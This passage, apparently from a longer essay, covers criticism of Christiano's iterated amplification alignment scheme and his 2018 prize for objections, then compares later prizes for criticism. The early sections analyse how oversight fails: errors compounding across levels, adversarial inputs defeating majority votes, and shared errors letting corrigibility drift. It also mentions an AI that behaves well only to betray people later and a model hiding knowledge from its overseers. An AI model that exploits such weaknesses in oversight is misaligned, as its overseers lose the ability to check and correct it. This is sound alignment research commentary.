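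Let pᵢ be the probability that level i misses a danger in this way. If the misses are independent, the probability that a chain of n levels has none is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The logarithm of this product is the sum of log(1 − pᵢ) over the levels. An endless chain has a nonzero chance of avoiding every miss only if that sum is finite. When pᵢ is small, log(1 − pᵢ) is close to −pᵢ, so the miss rates must also add up to a finite total.

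Any constant rate fails this condition, however small. With a 1% miss rate at each of 100 levels, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the rate starts at 1% and halves at each level, the rates add up to less than 2% however long the chain becomes, so the chance of any miss stays below 2% even if the misses are not independent.

If the miss rate must halve at each level, the tenth level could miss only about one danger in 51,000, and testers would need roughly 150,000 trials without a miss to be 95% confident that it met this standard. The commenter's main worry was that the developers of A[3] can't test it on questions that only A[10] will think of asking. Those questions could be very strange by the standards of A[3], and a much cleverer AI might be able to exploit A[3]'s weaknesses.

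Christiano replied that amplification breaks a hard question into simpler parts, which should eventually resemble the questions in the training data, rather than handing the question to a weaker but safer model. He also narrowed the definition of a miss to exclude wrong guesses about what the user wants, as long as the AI treats them as provisional and does nothing irreversibly bad. He was optimistic that a smarter agent could recognise the serious failures and that a model could learn never to make them, though he wrote that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme". He agreed that the questions would change as the system grew, and that developers would need a guarantee about questions they couldn't yet sample. He thought getting that guarantee would be hard, but a good deal easier than the full problem.

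His reply lowers the miss rates, but the condition on their sum still applies. Even if pᵢ covers only irreversible failures, it has to fall quickly enough from level to level. Splitting tasks also creates more places where something can go wrong.

Reliability amplification is supposed to make the error rates fall. Suppose that an answer rests on ten parts, that an error in any part spoils it, and that three complete copies of the process then vote. If each part has a 0.1% chance of error, each copy has about a 1% chance, and the vote reduces this to 0.03%. The next round starts from this lower rate, and the rates fall faster than in the halving example. But if each part starts with a 1% chance of error, each copy has nearly a 10% chance, and the vote reduces this only to about 2.6%. Errors then grow with every round, as they do in this example whenever the starting rate for each part is above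 about 0.35%.

These figures assume that the copies err independently and can recognise a right answer, and Christiano saw problems with both assumptions. Many questions have several acceptable answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely, and the copies with good answers can't agree on one, a vote may leave the error rate at 1%. A bad copy that is smarter than the others could also sway them. And an enemy would look for inputs that make a vote less reliable than a single copy. For example, if an input fools each copy 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

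The cycle was stable on OpenAI's toy problems, but that is only slightly reassuring here, because the hand-written overseer didn't make the mistakes a person would and nobody was trying to fool the system.

### Errors that every copy shares

In a prize entry, Luca Rade granted Christiano that voting works as intended, that security amplification removes every human weakness, and that informed oversight succeeds. Rade argued that iterated amplification would still fail to produce a corrigible AI, because of errors that no copy can see. Voting removes an error only if most copies recognise it. An error that they all share passes into the next model. Developers then copy that model thousands of times, and the error appears in many new forms.

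Rade expected errors to build up because a model sees what its overseer does but not the memories behind it. The model therefore learns to behave corrigibly without learning what corrigibility is, and attributes some of the overseer's decisions to the wrong causes. Each generation then copies a slightly different version of the behaviour. Voting keeps each new model close to the previous one but does not stop the series from drifting away from the original idea. Rade compared this drift to a random walk with very small steps. Behaviour that was safe during training may also have different effects later as the world changes.

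Nobody replied to Rade in the contest thread, but Christiano's "basin of attraction" implies an answer, since a model that starts out corrigible enough should become more so over the rounds. This kind of correction greatly limits how far a random walk drifts. After 10,000 random steps in one dimension, a walker is typically about 100 step-lengths from the start. If something also pulls the walker a tenth of the way back to the start before each step, the typical distance is only about 2.3 step-lengths, however long the walk continues.

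But the pull has to be towards what the user wants, not the previous model's version of it. Audits by the amplified group can't provide this pull if the group shares the error, because it will approve the mistake. The user can provide it, but only when the AI knows it might be wrong and asks. The toy problems didn't test this, because they had exact answers and no user whose wishes the AI could misunderstand.

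## What the prize changed, and later prizes for criticism

Christiano kept working on iterated amplification after the prize, and he doesn't seem to have credited any entry with changing his plans. When he announced the awards in *Prize for probable problems*, he wrote that the process had been useful for "clarifying my own thinking" and had shown him where to explain his work better. These results are modest for a $10,000 prize for evidence that the approach was doomed, but they are close to his stated aim of "a slightly better understanding of the challenges".

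### Christiano's work after the awards

In October 2018, Christiano and colleagues published a paper that developed the approach further but didn't answer the winning objections, since its toy problems involved neither human overseers nor hostile inputs. The essay series that began the same month presented the approach to a wider audience. Christiano's clearest published retreat is his later note that meta-execution can't work on its own, which he didn't attribute to the prize.

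AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records an interview from August 2019, 15 months after the awards. Christiano was still relatively optimistic about iterated amplification. Even if it turned out not to be the answer, he expected it to share subproblems with whatever else became important. The interviewers asked what evidence might change his mind about the risk from AI. He mentioned seeing an AI behave well only in order to betray people later, learning how well simple oversight works, and learning how institutions handle similar problems. He also expected to learn from further thinking on paper, which the prize was meant to encourage.

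But Christiano said that learning no method could align an arbitrarily sophisticated AI would be "not necessarily that damning", because some method might still work nearly all the time. An argument that iterated amplification has an upper limit, which would have qualified for the prize, might therefore have won money without changing his plans. He added that his views fluctuated from day to day more than they really changed, so he might have struggled to say how any single entry had affected them.

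By December 2021, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, where he turned to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers can't check. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the security camera. The AI may know the diamond is gone, and its developers need a way to get it to tell them. Christiano doesn't appear to have linked this move to the 2018 objections. The problem overlaps with informed oversight, but he had already listed that as an obstacle himself before anyone entered.

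### Paying for new ideas instead

Christiano was also funding the AI Alignment Prize, which rewarded new technical, philosophical and strategic ideas. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) received over 40 entries in the first round, at the end of 2017, and gave six people a total of $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. The fourth round, in the second half of 2018, attracted ten entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded $20,000 for that round, including $2,500 to Dai, and then closed the prize (*Announcement*). Between the first and fourth rounds, the payout per entry rose from less than $375 to $2,000, but the number of entries fell by more than three-quarters.

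Vladimir Slepnev, who had suggested closing the prize, thought nobody would do good safety work "just for a chance at 5K dollars". He thought prestige was a stronger incentive, but one that shrank as fewer people entered. Some readers complained that the money mostly went to researchers who would have done the work anyway. One reader checked all 16 awards and found no winner whose full-time project was something other than alignment. A winner replied that he had been studying molecule design and had developed his idea in his spare time, perhaps five to ten hours a week.

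The prize did make a difference for some people. Scott Garrabrant, who won the first round, told Mowshowitz and colleagues that his post had been sitting in his drafts for months, one-fifth written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it otherwise. One reader started putting effort into alignment because of the prize, but was confident that the money wasn't the reason. The reader guessed that the prize showed amateurs that serious researchers wanted to hear from them.

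Christiano's prize for criticism had a similarly mixed record as an incentive. Dai wrote the winning post for reasons other than the prize, but prize money was evidently some encouragement to Saunders. He was disappointed when the AI Alignment Prize closed, and told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that he had hoped recognition and a little money would help him finish more write-ups during his PhD. He called Christiano's contest "similarly structured".

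### Later offers

Many of the later offers came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. None of them seems to have copied Christiano's. In May 2019 Milan Griffes, who considered psychedelic drugs a promising cause for charity, offered $700 for arguments against that view. Griffes said the offer was modeled on a $100 prize for the best argument against donating to the EA Hotel. The EA Forum's *Prizes and contests* dates that prize to March 2019. Griffes apparently heard of Christiano's offer only after the awards, when a commenter linked to it.

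Prizes for criticism became much larger in 2022. In June, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) announced a $100,000 contest for criticism of effective altruism. In September, GiveWell, which recommends charities, asked for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates and said that excellent entries might change how it allocated millions of dollars (*Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest*, 2022).

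The largest offer came that same month from the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its assumptions about AI. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the prize, wrote that the winners were very unlikely to receive any money. He advised entrants to save their work for a contest that the foundation Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that this contest drew 135 entries.

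A 2026 contest offered prizes for the best critiques of a single philosophical argument. As PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026) summarises it, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that our evidence about the distant effects of our actions is too coarse to show which action does more good overall. The grant-maker Macroscopic Ventures funded the prizes. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, counted 76 essays.

| Offer | Money | Entries | Who decided |
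|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | $10,000 to three winners | No count announced | Christiano |
| Psychedelics, 2019 | $700 for the three most popular arguments, plus an award for Griffes's favourite | At least 6 | Forum voters and Griffes |
| EA criticism, 2022 | $100,000 planned, with up to $100,000 more for outstanding work | – | 13 judges |
| Future Fund, 2022 | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize, probably never paid | – | The fund, with a panel of forecasters as a check |
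| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $225,000 to six winning entries | 135 | A panel of judges |
| DiGiovanni's argument, 2026 | $5,500 to three essays; judges withheld a prize of up to $50,000 | 76 | Three judges, including DiGiovanni |

Larger prizes did not reliably bring in more entries. Open Philanthropy paid out about $1,670 per entry and the 2026 contest about $72, although the chance of the $50,000 prize may have attracted some of the essayists. Essays were also easier to produce by 2026. The organisers of that contest published only a selection and, according to a note to *Selected Cluelessness Critique Competition Entries*, left out some pieces that were unreadable because AI had generated them.

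### When the target is the judge

Anon3241, a reader of the 2026 announcement, found it strange that the jury included both the author being criticized and a co-author, and asked whether this would muddle their incentives. The judges later saw some promise in the winning essays but withheld the largest prize because, Aldred and Tremlett reported, the essays had not significantly changed the judges' minds. The result would have been the same whether the essays were weak or DiGiovanni was hard to persuade, and outsiders can't easily tell which was the case.

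Christiano had even more control in 2018, since he paid for the prize, judged it and was defending his own idea. Beckstead gave the best defence of such an arrangement when he explained why the Future Fund would judge its own contest. The fund wanted to improve the beliefs that guided its spending, and it didn't expect anyone else to treat its verdicts as authoritative. Only Christiano could say whether an argument had changed his mind, but an independent judge could say whether it should have, which was probably more useful to everybody else who was relying on iterated amplification.

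Beckstead accepted that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit that this was a mistake. The fund therefore planned for a company called Good Judgment to choose a panel of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The panel would read some entries and name anyone to whom it would have given a prize. Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term questions. FTX collapsed before the contest closed, so the plan provides no evidence about whether such a check works.

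Vaintrob and colleagues divided the judging among 13 people instead. At least two judges were to read each entry, none had a veto, and those with a serious conflict of interest would stand aside. This made the result less dependent on one person's opinion, but several judges worked for organisations that entrants might want to criticise. A panel's choice of winners is also still subjective. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners in 2023, and that the judges had rewarded some entries for clear arguments despite rejecting their conclusions.

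Griffes tried to avoid the bias of a single judge by letting forum users vote. People upvoted many arguments soon after they appeared, and Griffes worried that the voters were expressing loyalty to a side. A commenter pointed out that early entries also had longer to collect votes. Griffes suggested that a future contest could collect the entries privately and publish them all at once before opening the voting.

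### What an objection has to show

Griffes's contest received six arguments against psychedelics within four hours, including the eventual winner. Griffes concluded that people were offering opinions they already held and ignoring the case in the announcement. Entrants objected that Griffes had asked for the best arguments against psychedelics, not for answers to particular points, and that several of them had answered those points anyway. Griffes admitted overstating the complaint. The contest still made Griffes less enthusiastic about political campaigns for psychedelics and more enthusiastic about research.

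Christiano had reduced this risk by listing the obstacles he already knew about and describing the kind of argument he wanted. DiGiovanni went further by holding an *AMA* ("ask me anything") in July 2026, before entries closed, to help readers write better essays. Misunderstandings still remained, and EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* lists a post from 1 September, after the results, in which DiGiovanni tried to clear some of them up.

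The Future Fund used numbers to define success. Beckstead estimated a 15% chance that, if people built artificial general intelligence by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential through loss of control of AI. The fund offered $500,000 for a published analysis that lowered this estimate to 7% or raised it to 35%. It set similar thresholds for when such an AI would arrive.

Tying a prize to a number makes the target clear, but it excludes objections that don't change the number. Someone who agreed with the 15% but argued that the fund was supporting the wrong kind of safety work could not win. When a commenter pointed this out, Beckstead replied that the fund wanted to start with something it could explain and judge cleanly. The commenter also thought that the fund's estimate of the cost of solving alignment might be much easier to change, and that changing it would matter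 as much for deciding where to spend money.

People may also hold such numbers loosely. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation, but warned that all his numbers were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if asked again. Beckstead's wide thresholds offer some protection against this, because a move from 15% to 7% is less likely to reflect a passing mood than a move from 15% to 14%. However, they also mean that several good arguments could each shift the estimate a little and win nothing.

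Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize, made a broader complaint about the 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. He argued that the rules encouraged criticism of the movement's tactics, and to some extent its strategy, but took its basic assumptions for granted, and he listed 21 of them. The contest's organisers said they would reward work that changed their minds, but they also listed seven virtues they would look for, such as being constructive and recommending specific actions. Mowshowitz thought these would steer people away from more fundamental challenges, which often don't come with specific recommendations.

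The rules were less restrictive than this suggests. Vaintrob and colleagues did not require an entry to have every virtue, suggested moral questions as a topic, and welcomed broad criticism of EA, although they thought focused critiques had a better chance of being new. Mowshowitz's own essay won one of the smaller prizes. He later described the essay as largely a failed experiment that had not changed minds, and he saw little sign that anyone had acted on its objection.

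FTX, which had funded the contest, collapsed about six weeks after the organisers announced the winners. One reader complained that the contest had done nothing to prevent the collapse and that the judges had ignored an entry about conflicts of interest. Hardly anyone outside FTX saw the collapse coming, so this is weak evidence against the contest. But people who hope for money from a funder have an obvious reason not to investigate that funder, and a prize the funder pays for doesn't remove that reason.

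Christiano's rules also left out some important objections. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* worried that iterated amplification might make the world more dangerous by looking safe enough to use. Policymakers trying to win a war or keep up with economic rivals might dismiss hostile inputs and hidden optimisation as obscure problems. The commenter recognised that other safety research could have the same effect, but thought the danger was greater for an approach that looked plausibly safe. This is a serious reason to hesitate over the approach, but Christiano was paying for evidence that it couldn't work.

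In 2026, entrants had to challenge one of DiGiovanni's premises, defend a counterargument or propose a constructive solution. One reader of *Announcing*, the call for entries, didn't know how to challenge the key premise because it looked like a bare assertion, which the reader didn't find convincing. Rules like these help judges compare essays, but they are awkward for a critic who thinks the author hasn't given an argument to refute.

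### Whether the money is well spent

Christiano paid critics mainly because many people favoured his approach or something like it, so finding any fatal flaw early would be extremely valuable. He also thought a thorough objection could be useful even if no supporter replied, because other readers might find it convincing, which is a good reason to make entries public. The $10,000 may therefore have bought something useful even if Christiano himself changed little, since the winning arguments remained available to anyone considering the approach.

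Vaintrob and colleagues argued that people produce too little good criticism because checking someone else's work is often thankless. They thought charities needed criticism more than businesses, which eventually fail if they can't make a profit. They also hoped to make criticism a normal part of the movement. They considered whether a contest would punish the people being criticized, and replied that fair criticism should be good news because it suggests the work addressed an important question. They accepted that criticism isn't always pleasant and offered to help anyone facing bad-faith attacks.

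It is less certain that prizes produce much new criticism. In 2023, alongside its own contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI. The tournament had ended in October 2022, five months before the contest opened. As with Dai's post in 2018, the contest had not prompted the criticism that most impressed the funder.

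This is an argument for rewarding good criticism after it appears, as Christiano did by accepting older work. Such awards also waste less of people's time. A commenter on *We should run more EA contests* had felt obliged to "buy a raffle ticket" in a writing contest, but missed the deadline after spending a few hours on an entry. The commenter recommended more rewards for finished work, and narrower contests that would draw fewer people away from useful projects. But rewards for past work encourage new work only if people expect more rewards to follow. A reader of the announcement that closed the AI Alignment Prize thought it might take over a year of regular prizes to create that expectation, whereas Christiano offered his prize for criticism only once.

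Prizes may also influence which subjects people discuss. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022), Sam Duncan objected that even essays attacking the Future Fund's views would draw academics towards AI risk and away from problems such as climate change and health care. A commenter on Peter Wildeford's *Notes on how prizes may fail* (2022) saw the same effect as an advantage, because a prize can bring people from other fields into work they would not otherwise do. The effect is less of a concern for a $10,000 offer on a technical forum than for a $1.5 million one aimed at the world's experts.

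In *AI safety prizes*, a 2026 proposal for new prizes, Oscar Delaney argued that prizes work best when nobody can predict who will succeed and a solution is easy to check. He favoured prizes for devices that verify how a data centre is using its chips, because organisers can specify in detail what such a device must do. He was pessimistic about writing a comparable specification for alignment, and thought judging which alignment papers were best might be a poor use of experts' time. One person who replied had lost some enthusiasm for essay prizes since the Future Fund's offer, and thought seeking out entrants and giving them quick feedback mattered more than a large prize.

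Christiano's offer meets the first of Delaney's conditions better than the second. He could hardly have known in advance to commission Langlois's comparison with return-oriented programming, and an open offer was a cheap way to find it. The comparison was harder to check, because nobody has shown that meta-execution contains the kind of mistake an attacker would need. Christiano therefore had to judge the value of an unproved suspicion, and he awarded it $3,000.
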